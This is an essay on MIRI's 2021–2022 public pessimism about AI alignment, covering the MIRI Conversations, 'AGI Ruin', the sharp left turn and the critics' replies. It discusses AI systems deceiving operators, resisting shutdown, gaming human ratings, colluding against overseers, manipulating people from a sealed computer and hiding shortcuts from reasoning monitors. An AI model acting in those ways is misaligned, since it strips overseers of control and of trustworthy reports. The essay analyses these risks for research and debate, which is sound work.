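# MIRI's public pessimism, 2021–2022: the MIRI Conversations, "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin"

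## MIRI before the debates, and who took part in them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI smarter than people. Between September 2021 and July 2022, its two leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, said publicly that they expected humanity to fail to make such AI safe, and that the failure would probably kill everyone. They debated this with researchers who thought the odds were better, and MIRI published the debates. The main texts are the MIRI Conversations, which are a set of chat logs, Yudkowsky's posts "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin", and two posts by Soares. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do across many fields what human intelligence can do.

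Yudkowsky and Soares had lost confidence in their main line of research by December 2020. Over the previous two decades, MIRI had changed its mind several times about what would help. Readers who came across the 2021–2022 texts in 2022 often took them for a sudden turn.

### From speeding AI up to aligning it

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By MIRI's later account, the founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever its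 camera sees no dirt, and learns to cover the camera, is competent but misaligned.

The orthogonality thesis, which replaced the founders' assumption, holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) discussed an AGI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Such a machine could understand chemistry, engineering and human ethics better than any person and still have making diamond as its only goal.

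For some years MIRI worked more on building communities than on research. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and helped establish the "rationality community", a network of people interested in better reasoning, many of whom were also interested in threats to human survival. In 2013 it took its present name and cut back on outreach. MIRI (2013) explained that institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had more prestige when addressing the public, while Yudkowsky had done more than anyone on the technical work. Mathematical results also attracted readers faster than strategy papers did. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

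### Agent foundations

The mathematical programme that followed, called agent foundations, is research on how idealised agents reason, decide and accept correction. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the reasons for it in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Soares became MIRI's executive director in June 2015 and led the organisation throughout the events described below. Yudkowsky remained its best-known researcher.

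Soares and Fallenstein started from instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give an agent reasons to seek power and avoid shutdown. The diamond-making AGI needs carbon, energy and factories, some of which people already use, and it will stop making diamond if someone switches it off. It could therefore end up in conflict with people without hating them or craving power. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that a superintelligent system would by default have incentives to deceive its operators and resist their attempts to correct it.

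They also distrusted testing. One of their examples came from Bird and Layzell, who in 2002 described an evolutionary search program meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a crude radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit oscillated on the bench, but presumably would not have in a room without computers. This is a case of distributional shift, a difference between the situations a system is trained in and those it is later used in. The designers could not have found the fault by running more tests in the same laboratory.

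Soares and Fallenstein wanted an account of why a system should be expected to behave well, in addition to tests, and they took computer chess as their model. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the full tree of possible continuations. No computer can do this, but a programmer who understands the ideal knows what a practical chess program is approximating. General intelligence had no equivalent. The closest was Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which Marcus Hutter extended to agents that act, but it treats the agent as standing outside the world it studies. A real AI runs on hardware inside that world, and it can model that hardware and seize control of the channel through which its reward arrives.

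Progress on this programme was slowest in the areas that bear most directly on controlling an AI. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Soares graded the year's best result in each area from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable). The area that covers logical uncertainty scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016. Its best-known product is logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Error tolerance, which asks how to build an agent that accepts correction from fallible designers, scored 1 in both years, though Soares had forecast a 3 each time. Value specification, the problem of conveying to an AI what it should want, scored 1 and then 2.

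### The unpublished programme of 2017–2020

By 2017 MIRI's senior staff also thought AGI might arrive sooner than they had expected. They cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had overtaken the best human Go players in a few months without any large conceptual advance. The shift was moderate, and they still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035. But it left less time for slow theoretical work, and MIRI began a second programme that relied on writing software and could employ engineers as well as mathematicians.

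In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) outlined MIRI's research but withheld the technical content. He and his colleagues were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers in many small steps to reduce error. Gradient descent works on almost any problem, but it produces systems whose workings people cannot read. MIRI wanted a similarly broad optimisation method that people could understand and direct from the start. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a language popular with logicians, and Soares warned that the code would not be classifying pictures of cats any time soon. The near-term aim was "deconfusion", his term for becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. A student today can reason about it more coherently than the best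 mathematicians of 1700 could, because later mathematicians worked out the concepts.

MIRI also made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", which meant that results stayed inside the organisation unless somebody decided to release them. Soares worried that a real understanding of optimisation might help others build more powerful AI before anyone could align it. He added that researchers thought more freely in private, where they did not have to vet each idea for danger as they worked. He acknowledged that recruits, donors and outside scientists would all find MIRI's work harder to judge, and he expected MIRI to face most of these difficulties in full. He was also hopeful about the research, writing that nobody on the team expected it to die out soon.

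The project lasted two more years as a main effort. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published on 21 December 2020, the chief operating officer Malo Bourgon reported limited progress and quoted Soares at length. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. He thought the work was going too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive, and that it was worth giving up for something with a real chance of success. MIRI was "in a state of regrouping". Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the programme, and others looked for new directions. The smaller agent foundations team continued its work.

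MIRI's budget grew from $1.75 million in 2016 to slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, though part of the 2020 figure covered moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

It is hard to judge how much evidence this failure provides about the difficulty of alignment. MIRI had published almost none of the work, so outsiders could not choose among Soares's three explanations, and neither could Soares. An ambitious attempt to replace the foundations of machine learning can fail for reasons that have little to do with whether machine learning systems can be aligned. MIRI's leaders took no comfort from that. They were no less pessimistic about everyone else's approaches after being disappointed by their own, and they said that whatever they tried next was unlikely to resemble the directions popular elsewhere.

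### From private chats to public posts

With no large research programme of their own to run, Yudkowsky and Soares spent more of 2021 and 2022 explaining their views and arguing with people who rejected them. This reversed a policy. Three years earlier Soares had written that MIRI's work was research and that it would leave persuasion to others. The main dates are these:

- **Early September 2021:** in a chat about possible interventions, Yudkowsky calls the state of the game "incredibly grim" and says that success would now take a "miracle", by which he means a surprise that makes the problem easier than his model says.
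- **5 September to 27 November 2021:** the participants hold the MIRI Conversations.
- **November 2021 to February 2022:** MIRI publishes the logs.
- **1 April 2022:** Yudkowsky posts "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". Bensinger (2022), in *July 2022 Newsletter*, told readers that only the title was a joke.
- **5 June 2022:** Yudkowsky posts "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities".
- **June 2022:** Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, introduces the "sharp left turn", his name for the point at which an AI's capabilities generalise far beyond training and its alignment does not.
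- **12 July 2022:** Soares follows with his post on how various plans miss the hard bits, a review of other researchers' proposals.

These posts were pessimistic about humanity's chances of building AGI safely, but MIRI's leaders did not want AGI never to be built. Bensinger reminded readers in the same newsletter that they thought a future without AGI would lose nearly all of its potential value.

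The Conversations took place on Discord, in channels that MIRI had set up for them. Soares moderated the first, between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, and he and Ngo kept running summaries in a shared document where others could comment. Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited and posted the series. Without changing the substance, the editors corrected typing errors and a few confusing sentences, moved some messages so that replies followed what they answered, and removed the names of people who did not want to be cited. MIRI called the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw" and said that it wanted to give a relatively unfiltered picture of the disagreement. It posted the logs on its own blog and on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the alignment field debates, and opened a general discussion there when the series ended.

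The format let readers see exactly what each person had said and in what order, including which questions went unanswered, but it was hard to read. In a preface to the log of his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky conceded that he had come with guesses about where the other side would get stuck and had pursued these when Ngo was asking about something else, which made him look evasive. He asked readers not to summarise the exchange by stating his "main" idea or "key" point. People get stuck on different steps, he said, and his arguments changed depending on whom he was talking to.

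The idea of a "pivotal act" comes up in the opening minutes of that log and recurs in all the later material. It means an action, taken with a powerful AI, that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky told Ngo that after AGI became possible there would be, at best, between three months and two years in which only a few actors had it. After that, too many would have code that could destroy the world if they turned up its intelligence, so somebody would have to carry out a pivotal act before then. His stock example was to release self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which AI runs. He said he did not plan to do this and that safer options existed. He used the example to convey how much power the act would need and how far outside ordinary politics it would lie.

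### The people on the other side

Ngo worked on AI governance at OpenAI and had earlier been a safety researcher at DeepMind. He and Yudkowsky talked on and off from 5 September to 4 October, mostly about whether an AI can be very capable without pursuing its own goals in dangerous ways.

Paul Christiano had led alignment research on language models at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, in 2021. His exchanges with Yudkowsky began on 14 September and ended, after a long gap, in late November. They were mainly about how quickly AI would become powerful. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the large grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, joined several of them. She had written a report that forecasts when AGI will arrive, based on estimates of the computing power that brains and evolution have used. Carl Shulman, a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity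 Institute and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, discussed the same subject on 21 and 22 September.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and one of the main private donors to AI safety, talked with Yudkowsky and Soares about how an AGI might think and when it might turn on its makers. Rohin Shah joined last, from 6 to 14 November. He was a research scientist at DeepMind and wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of the field's research. Beth Barnes and Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's superior at Open Philanthropy, made smaller contributions.

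Several of these people had long-standing ties to MIRI. Christiano was one of four participants, with Yudkowsky, in its first research workshop in November 2012 (MIRI 2013). Shulman was on its staff in 2013. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Tallinn, gave $903,000. These participants knew MIRI's concepts well and accepted many of them, so the Conversations are a poor guide to what a researcher who dismisses the danger entirely would say. The audio edition of Shah's Alignment Newsletter presented the first log as a disagreement between "optimists" and "pessimists", but the optimism was relative. Ngo opened by agreeing that for humans to align arbitrarily capable AIs "seems very difficult". He hoped they might not have to, because at some point AIs would be doing most of the work.

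## The case for expecting failure: "AGI Ruin" and the sharp left turn

Yudkowsky tried several times to write a well-organised list of reasons why AGI would be fatal, and failed. He instead published a poorly organised one, *AGI Ruin*, which he described as a series of rants. The last seven of its 43 items are about the state of the research field. The first 36 give his reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone, and they form a single argument when rearranged.

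"AGI Ruin" does not claim that alignment is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that had turned out to work. He compared the present to the decades when most neural networks used a fragile formula called the sigmoid. The formula that replaced it, ReLU, works much better. It just returns its input or zero, whichever is larger, yet it took decades to find.

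His standard for success is also low. He wrote that if anyone survives, "you solved alignment", and that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Soares accepted the same standard and thought it silly to demand provable guarantees. He complained that many people thought he considered alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level, which he called "flatly false". Alignment looked to him like the normal work of mastering a scientific field. He was pessimistic because almost nobody seemed to be working on the central problems, and because people would probably have to master general intelligence before they had much experience with it. So a reader could accept most of the technical points that follow and still be fairly hopeful, if there were time and room for mistakes.

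### Why a weak, safe AI is not enough

Yudkowsky saw no reason for AI to level off at human ability. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself (item 1). He also thought an AI could act on the physical world without a robot army. In his usual example, it emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins, which assemble into the first stage of a microscopic factory (item 2). The argument requires only that there be some route, not necessarily this one, that a much more intelligent system could find.

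Yudkowsky argued that if the leading developers refused to build such a system, they would only delay it. He had told Ngo that others would soon build one anyway, and he now predicted that five would do so within two years of the first (item 4). Building something as safe as a sponge, he pointed out, would not stop a less careful laboratory six months later (item 5). He therefore called for a pivotal act (item 6), but he held that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform one (item 7). If a safe system could, people would probably be close to doing it themselves.

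"AGI Ruin" uses a similar argument to reject having people check the AI's plan first. If they can follow all the plan's effects, the AI is weaker than they are in that domain (item 30). The essay also argues that developers can't limit an ability to its harmless uses, since a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones (item 8). They would have to run a system that could kill everyone and rely on its design to prevent that, as with a nuclear reactor core (item 9).

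The argument depends heavily on item 7, which has little support beyond a failed search and a judgement about how much power the task needs. Rohin Shah tested it in the final log of the MIRI Conversations, where he and Yudkowsky discussed AI assistants that would label the parts of a neural network in terms people understand, or help with literature reviews. Yudkowsky replied that if literature reviews could save the world, people should already be spending $50 million on them. This reply works against literature reviews, but is less effective against the idea that many modest kinds of help add up, which Ngo and Christiano defended in different forms.

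### One critical try, after training somewhere safer

In most engineering, people learn from failures. If alignment fails in an AI capable enough to kill everyone, people don't get another try, and "AGI Ruin" says in item 3 that most of the danger comes from this. Yudkowsky thought that with unlimited retries people would work out alignment within a century.

Shah pointed out that the point can mean two things. The first is that nobody recovers from losing control of a misaligned superintelligence, which is plainly true. The second is that experiments on weaker systems teach almost nothing about stronger ones, which is much less obvious, and Shah mostly rejected it. Yudkowsky answered that early failures do teach something. The researchers who gathered at Dartmouth in the 1950s, hoping for major progress on AI in one summer, learned that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not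 how to solve it.

In items 10 to 15, Yudkowsky explains why he expected so little from practice on weaker systems. Developers usually train a model by having it produce outputs, scoring them, and adjusting the model towards higher scores. They can't do this with outputs that kill the people doing the scoring (item 10), and they can't let an AI fail a thousand times at a pivotal act (item 11). So they must train it on safe tasks and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. The move from safe to dangerous tasks is a distributional shift, and higher intelligence adds to it by giving the system options it never had in training (item 12).

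Some problems may not show up early. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. If that problem appears about as early as a typical one, half or so of the others will appear only after it, when the evidence is already suspect (item 13). An AI can't seriously consider overthrowing its makers until it could succeed (item 14). If capabilities rise quickly, many safeguards may fail at about the same time (item 15).

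An October 2026 review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, bears on this step. METR examined the misalignment part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment to be low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

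This is roughly the situation that items 10 to 13 describe, and it makes the lack of a catastrophe so far poor evidence that alignment methods work. But it doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's prediction. One would expect the same finding now even if alignment were going to carry over well to stronger models, because nobody has yet tried these methods on a model strong enough to settle the matter.

### What training puts inside the system

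Yudkowsky argued that even if developers could write down exactly what they want as a loss function, the measure of error that training tries to minimise, training on it would not make the model want the same thing (item 16). Natural selection selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives passed on. It produced people who like food, sex and company, but who use contraception and mostly have never thought about genetic fitness. Training acts on behaviour, and nobody has a general way to install a particular goal inside a system or to verify that it is there (item 17).

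A model that learned its training signal perfectly would be no safer. If the signal comes from people pressing a button, the model can also score highly by deceiving them or seizing the button (item 18). No function of a webcam's images can guarantee that people outside its view are all right (item 19). Human raters also make predictable errors. The most accurate model of their ratings includes the errors, so an AI that maximises the ratings will look for cases where people judge badly (item 20).

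Items 21 and 22 explain why the same training might still produce excellent abilities. A system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, so training corrects the beliefs. Whatever its purpose, a system also needs roughly the same skills in finding out what is true and predicting the effects of its actions. But training does not correct a wrong goal as long as that goal leads to the right behaviour in training. An AI that wants to help its users and one that wants high ratings may act identically until they can fake the ratings. Yudkowsky concluded that once capabilities begin to generalise far, they generalise further than alignment does.

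Soares turned this into a story about timing. In his example, a fictional company, OpenMind, trains AIs in games and simulations. The AIs follow instructions in English, let designated characters remove them from games, and answer moral questions correctly, so the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system starts to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, and its incentive to stay switched on overrides its habit of accepting shutdown. This change, the sharp left turn, combines the sudden failure of safeguards in item 15 with the imbalance in items 21 and 22.

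He compared good reasoning to a well that many different systems slide into. Systems that reason well can still have different goals, and he saw no comparable well drawing those goals towards human wishes. The turn does not require an AI to rewrite its own code, since people overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

Soares anticipated the complaint that this is unfalsifiable. He said he could change his mind if he gained a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if he saw AI pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. He could not say in advance what those thresholds were. He would not count an AI's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way. He admitted that most of the advance warning he expected was already available, so people who were sceptical now would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. If the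 good behaviour of current models is such weak evidence, the case has to rest on theory and on human evolution, the one example both men kept returning to.

### How far the evolution analogy goes

Yudkowsky called evolution the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence, and said that it "broke alignment" late and fast. Ngo, commenting on Soares's post, thought this too blunt to be useful. He argued that AI development will resemble evolution in some ways and differ in others, and that any successful alignment method will exploit one of the differences. He also asked whether raising a child should count as an example of developing intelligence.

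Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made a more detailed objection in 2023, arguing that the sudden human advance had a cause specific to evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, but almost all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only small changes in the genes carry over. Pope estimated that a brain making two updates a second performs about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers don't throw away billions of steps of learning for each step they keep, so an AI could not get a comparable speedup by retaining more of what it learns.

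He also thought the analogy misdescribed the failure of alignment. Modern people learn their values afresh in a modern environment rather than carrying over values learned on the savannah, so ancient and modern people are more like two separate training runs than one model before and after deployment.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, reviewed the dispute in 2025 and agreed that evolution is a poor model of how people will train AGI. But he thought Pope had left out part of what drives human progress. Besides passing on ideas, people judge which ones make sense and keep building on those that survive, which lets them go far beyond anything their teachers knew.

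To replace the analogy, Byrnes imagined a designer called Ev who built human brains 100,000 years ago, gave them sensible drives such as a liking for sweet food, and tested them in Africa. She returns today to find ice cream, video games and birth control. Humans still have the drives she gave them, but have changed their surroundings so much that those drives lead to things she never foresaw. Byrnes worried that an AI able to keep making discoveries on its own would surprise its makers in the same way. He wrote in early 2025 that released models did not have this ability to any significant degree, and that their good behaviour therefore could not settle the question.

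Byrnes also acknowledged an argument for the opposite view, that it is often easier to know what one wants than how to get it. He had no idea how to make a super-plague, for example, but he was firmly against making one. An AI that has absorbed such preferences could apply them to abilities it acquires later. Joe Carlsmith, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's later book, added that natural selection could never have made people value genetic fitness itself, because they had no concept of it until recently. By contrast, language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in training. They might understand these concepts without caring about them, but later training can at least build on that understanding.

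Byrnes leaned towards pessimism but did not think the matter was settled. Even granting these objections, evolution proves that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce minds that want other things. But we can infer little from it about how often this will happen when the people doing the selecting can watch, intervene and choose the training data.

### Corrigibility and Shah's question

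Item 24 distinguishes two projects that Yudkowsky thought people confuse. The first is to build a "sovereign", an AI whose goals match what humanity would want on full reflection, so that it never needs correcting. He thought this was far too complicated for a first attempt. The second is to build a corrigible AI, which has imperfect goals but lets people correct it. He thought this was more workable, but still not workable enough.

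The difficulty is the same incentive to stay switched on (item 23). MIRI had tried and failed to find a mathematical description of an agent that would let people switch it off but would not try to make them do so. Yudkowsky compared the task to training a system on arithmetic until it grasps the general rules and then teaching it that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The exception may hold on problems like those in training but will probably fail on new ones, because it contradicts everything else the system has learned.

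Carlsmith thought corrigibility left more room for error than this. A sovereign AI's values must be almost exactly right because it will push them to extremes. An instruction-following AI only has to reject the chances to go rogue that it actually gets, and its reasons can be quite strange. He granted that an AI with long-term goals might find a way around its scruples, and he shared Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm at having to rely on those scruples.

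Shah and Yudkowsky had discussed the same issue in November 2021. Shah proposed training an AI to answer emails and messages, with users rating the replies. Yudkowsky said that building nanotechnology lay far outside such training, and that he expected "the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail". Shah agreed that nothing guaranteed safety, but he saw no strong reason to expect disaster and would not have been hugely shocked if the system learned from the safe examples alone what people wanted.

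Soares, who had joined the discussion, said that every task teaches an AI general methods of solving problems, but few tasks teach it human values, which have no simple boundary. Shah replied that text on the internet is full of human values and that training on people's ratings is not that far from training on those values. A week later he said that when he asked why an AI would have a bad goal, he kept getting a circular answer. People would tell him what a powerful AI would do if it had one.

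That question went unanswered for three months. On 21 February 2022 Yudkowsky, unhappy that the log ended there, returned to it and gave the two reasons that became items 16 and 20. He argued that training a system on an objective does not give it that objective, and that human feedback contains systematic errors. These are real reasons to expect trouble, but they do less to justify near-certainty, which was Shah's main complaint. Shah could agree that guaranteeing safety would require solving each problem without agreeing that failing to solve one meant almost certain death. Yudkowsky's defence was that surprises from powerful technologies are bad more often than good, as when an engineer misunderstands a rocket and it explodes.

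### Watching the AI and reading its thoughts

The remaining items are about catching a misaligned AI before it does harm. People cannot foresee every option that a more intelligent system considers, or trace all the consequences of what it proposes (items 28 and 29). A system that understands its situation can also choose outputs to mislead them (item 31). Using AIs to check one another fails if they can make deals that exclude people (items 34 and 35). An AI confined to a sealed computer can still talk to its operators, who can be manipulated (item 36).

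Looking inside the system seems more promising, though in 2022 researchers could say very little about what the numbers in a large network meant (item 25). Yudkowsky doubted that the system's concepts would resemble human ones (item 33), or that training on human writing would reproduce the thinking behind it (item 32). Carlsmith was more hopeful about the concepts, since researchers often find recognisably human ones in current models, but he warned that these are also the easiest to notice.

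Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that reading an AI's bad thoughts does not remove them. A careful company that found its AI planning murder could refuse to run it, but a less careful company would then catch up (item 26). If the careful company trained the AI until the detector stopped going off, it would reward both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect (item 27).

Google ran into this when it mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run, as described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought it a great improvement.

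That is good evidence for the mechanism in item 27, and the effect appeared without superintelligence or a plan to deceive. However, the shortcuts were ways of cheating on tasks, and developers can look in places other than written reasoning. Google noticed the effect and cites it to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Leaving the reasoning alone keeps it more useful as a warning, and a developer who reads about a shortcut there can repair the task that rewarded it. Such repairs work while mistakes are survivable, which according to item 3 will not last.

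## The replies, and where the two sides part

The critics mainly disputed how long mistakes will stay survivable and how much people can get done in that time. Ngo, Christiano and Shah accepted that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. But they expected an earlier period when AI would be better than people at many useful things and still be unable to take over. Researchers would then have capable systems to study and work with, and governments might start to take the danger seriously. On this view, people only have to align the next AI at each stage, and they can use the previous one to help.

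This position does not depend on any one alignment method. In his first conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he wasn't confident that any particular technique would align an AGI, and that he was uncertain how hard the problem would be, with a broad range of difficulty possible. That is difficult to argue against, because refuting one proposal doesn't rule out the other possibilities. Yudkowsky had to show that the useful period would not exist, or that people could not do enough with it.

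### Must a useful AI be a dangerous planner?

Yudkowsky called the dangerous ingredient consequentialism, by which he meant searching through possible courses of events and choosing actions that lead to a high-scoring outcome, rather than the moral theory. A cat does a little of this. If the mouse were somewhere else, the cat would still catch it, so something in the cat must be selecting movements by where they lead. When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed where in the brain this happens, Yudkowsky said there may be no single place. Evolution and the cat's own successes and failures have adjusted many small parts until they all contribute to catching mice.

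He wanted people to stop looking for the danger in an AI's motives. In one of his thought experiments, a malfunctioning time machine emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no thoughts, but if killing its operators leads to more paperclips, it will emit outputs that kill them.

Ngo imagined an AI that writes plans for hypothetical situations but never carries them out. Yudkowsky granted that this would be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it, but objected that an operator could give it the real world as its hypothetical situation, and the same machinery would then be making real plans. Ngo next asked whether training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time working out how to kill the operators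 is lethal.

Soares thought part of this had not been understood, and a few days later he explained it in writing with a laser analogy. He argued that a plan able to force history into a narrow outcome, such as nobody ever building a dangerous AI, has to keep working when things go wrong, much as a laser aimed at a distant target has to refocus in fog and change direction when it meets a mirror. The plan's parts also have to work together. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples, and then two apples for four oranges, has lost an orange. A plan that avoids such waste everywhere behaves as if it had consistent preferences, but the mathematics does not determine what those preferences are.

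People disturb an AI's plan when they switch the AI off or change its goals. Developers therefore want the plan to correct for nearly every disturbance except the ones they cause themselves. Soares thought somebody with enough understanding could build in this exception, but he expected ordinary training to produce the general ability to stay on target without it.

The laser analogy explains well why corrigibility and competence might conflict, but it applies to plans that must succeed against almost any obstacle. Soares guessed that Ngo might accept all of this and conclude that people should save the world without lasers. Soares himself thought that systems like GPT-3 had memorised vast numbers of shallow patterns, and he expected that they would neither save nor destroy the world.

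Ngo also doubted that the concept predicted much. In their next conversation, he and Yudkowsky compared it with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at improving it further. Yudkowsky had stressed this idea in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. AI then became far more capable without it, because developers used much more computing power. Yudkowsky said that his argument had been correct about recursive self-improvement, but that something more boring had happened first. He conceded that if he was wrong about other things, he might well be wrong in a similar way.

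Ngo answered that a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes incorrect once someone adds the premise that nothing else will intervene. The step from consequentialism to extinction needs that premise. Yudkowsky responded that he already allowed for surprises and saw no reason to expect one at this particular point. He put the chance that a miracle would save humanity below 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one. That is a fair reply to someone counting on a particular surprise, but Ngo was only arguing for less confidence, which the history of recursive self-improvement supports.

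When Ngo asked what predictive successes the underlying theory had, Yudkowsky cited the Apollo programme, in which brains that had evolved for the savannah got people to the Moon. The Moon landing is a striking example of general ability, but it was already well known before the theory was applied to AI.

On 25 September 2021, Ngo noted that AI had mastered chess, Go and protein folding with systems much less general than people had thought necessary. He expected this to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research. His hope depended on how developers would train such systems. They could train a model to predict text and other data, reward it for bounded tasks, or reward it for reaching long-term goals in a rich environment. Most of his probability of catastrophe came from the third method, which he thought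 was a long way off because feedback on long-term goals in the real world arrives slowly.

He supported this with the example of chimpanzees, which he thought had fairly general intelligence that evolution never directed towards science. An AI that has learned only to answer questions might be as poorly suited to influencing the world as chimpanzees are to doing science. Beth Barnes did not find this intuitive, because predicting the world seemed to her much more similar to influencing it than surviving among chimpanzees is to doing science.

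Yudkowsky asked which questions would save the world if an AI answered them. He told Ngo he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends, but not with something designing nanomachines. A theorem-prover doesn't need to represent the physical world, but a scientist has to form hypotheses about it and think up experiments, which already involves choosing plans for their consequences.

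AI has since become much better at mathematics. That fits Ngo's forecast, but it is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who had allowed for mathematical gains that large. A better test is whether AI can be strong in some skills and weak in others, as Ngo hoped. LessWrong users who revisited "AGI Ruin" in April 2026 disagreed. Some pointed out that companies spend heavily on separate training environments for separate skills, and that a model improves most at whatever it practises. Others replied that each new generation of models is still better at nearly everything. Both observations can be true, and together they suggest that developers can favour some abilities over others but can't choose each one separately.

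The gap that Ngo relied on may also be closing. He had imagined an AI that does excellent experimental work for hours or days but forgets what it is doing after a week, because nobody trained it to keep going. METR measures something related, the time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Customers want agents that can finish long jobs, so companies have good reason to train them to keep going.

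Some of this disagreement was about governments, since someone who thinks they can do a lot needs much less from the AI and can settle for a safer one. Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed milder ways to end the danger, such as monitoring AI projects well enough that the United States and China could work on a joint one, or demonstrating the risk convincingly enough to scare leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky thought the first was politically unrealistic. He thought the second would require superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst ability to try to align. Ngo later guessed that keeping every country but the United States and China from leading in AI would take about as much effort as banning chemical and biological weapons, while Yudkowsky's estimate was closer to the effort of the First World War.

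### How sudden is takeoff?

Christiano's 2018 article "Takeoff Speeds" gave the field its usual test for a soft, or slow, takeoff. World output has to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already worth a great deal of money.

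As MIRI summarised the debate, Christiano thought that systems like GPT-3 already contained the essential technology, and that more computing power would steadily increase their impact over the coming decades. Yudkowsky argued for a hard takeoff. In his view, nobody yet knew how to build AGI, so nobody could predict the path to it, and whoever succeeded would probably take the world by surprise. He thought the new system would then quickly become able to save or destroy the world. He had told Ngo that he expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and an AI that would destroy the world if someone turned it up.

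A soft takeoff would let people see alignment failures in weaker systems and would make it harder for any one AI to get far ahead of the others. But it would not guarantee safety. If people used the extra years badly, Yudkowsky could still be right about the outcome even if he was wrong about the speed.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. They looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world. Yudkowsky named some events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and a $10 trillion training run. Christiano did not expect the training run either, at least not until after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI.

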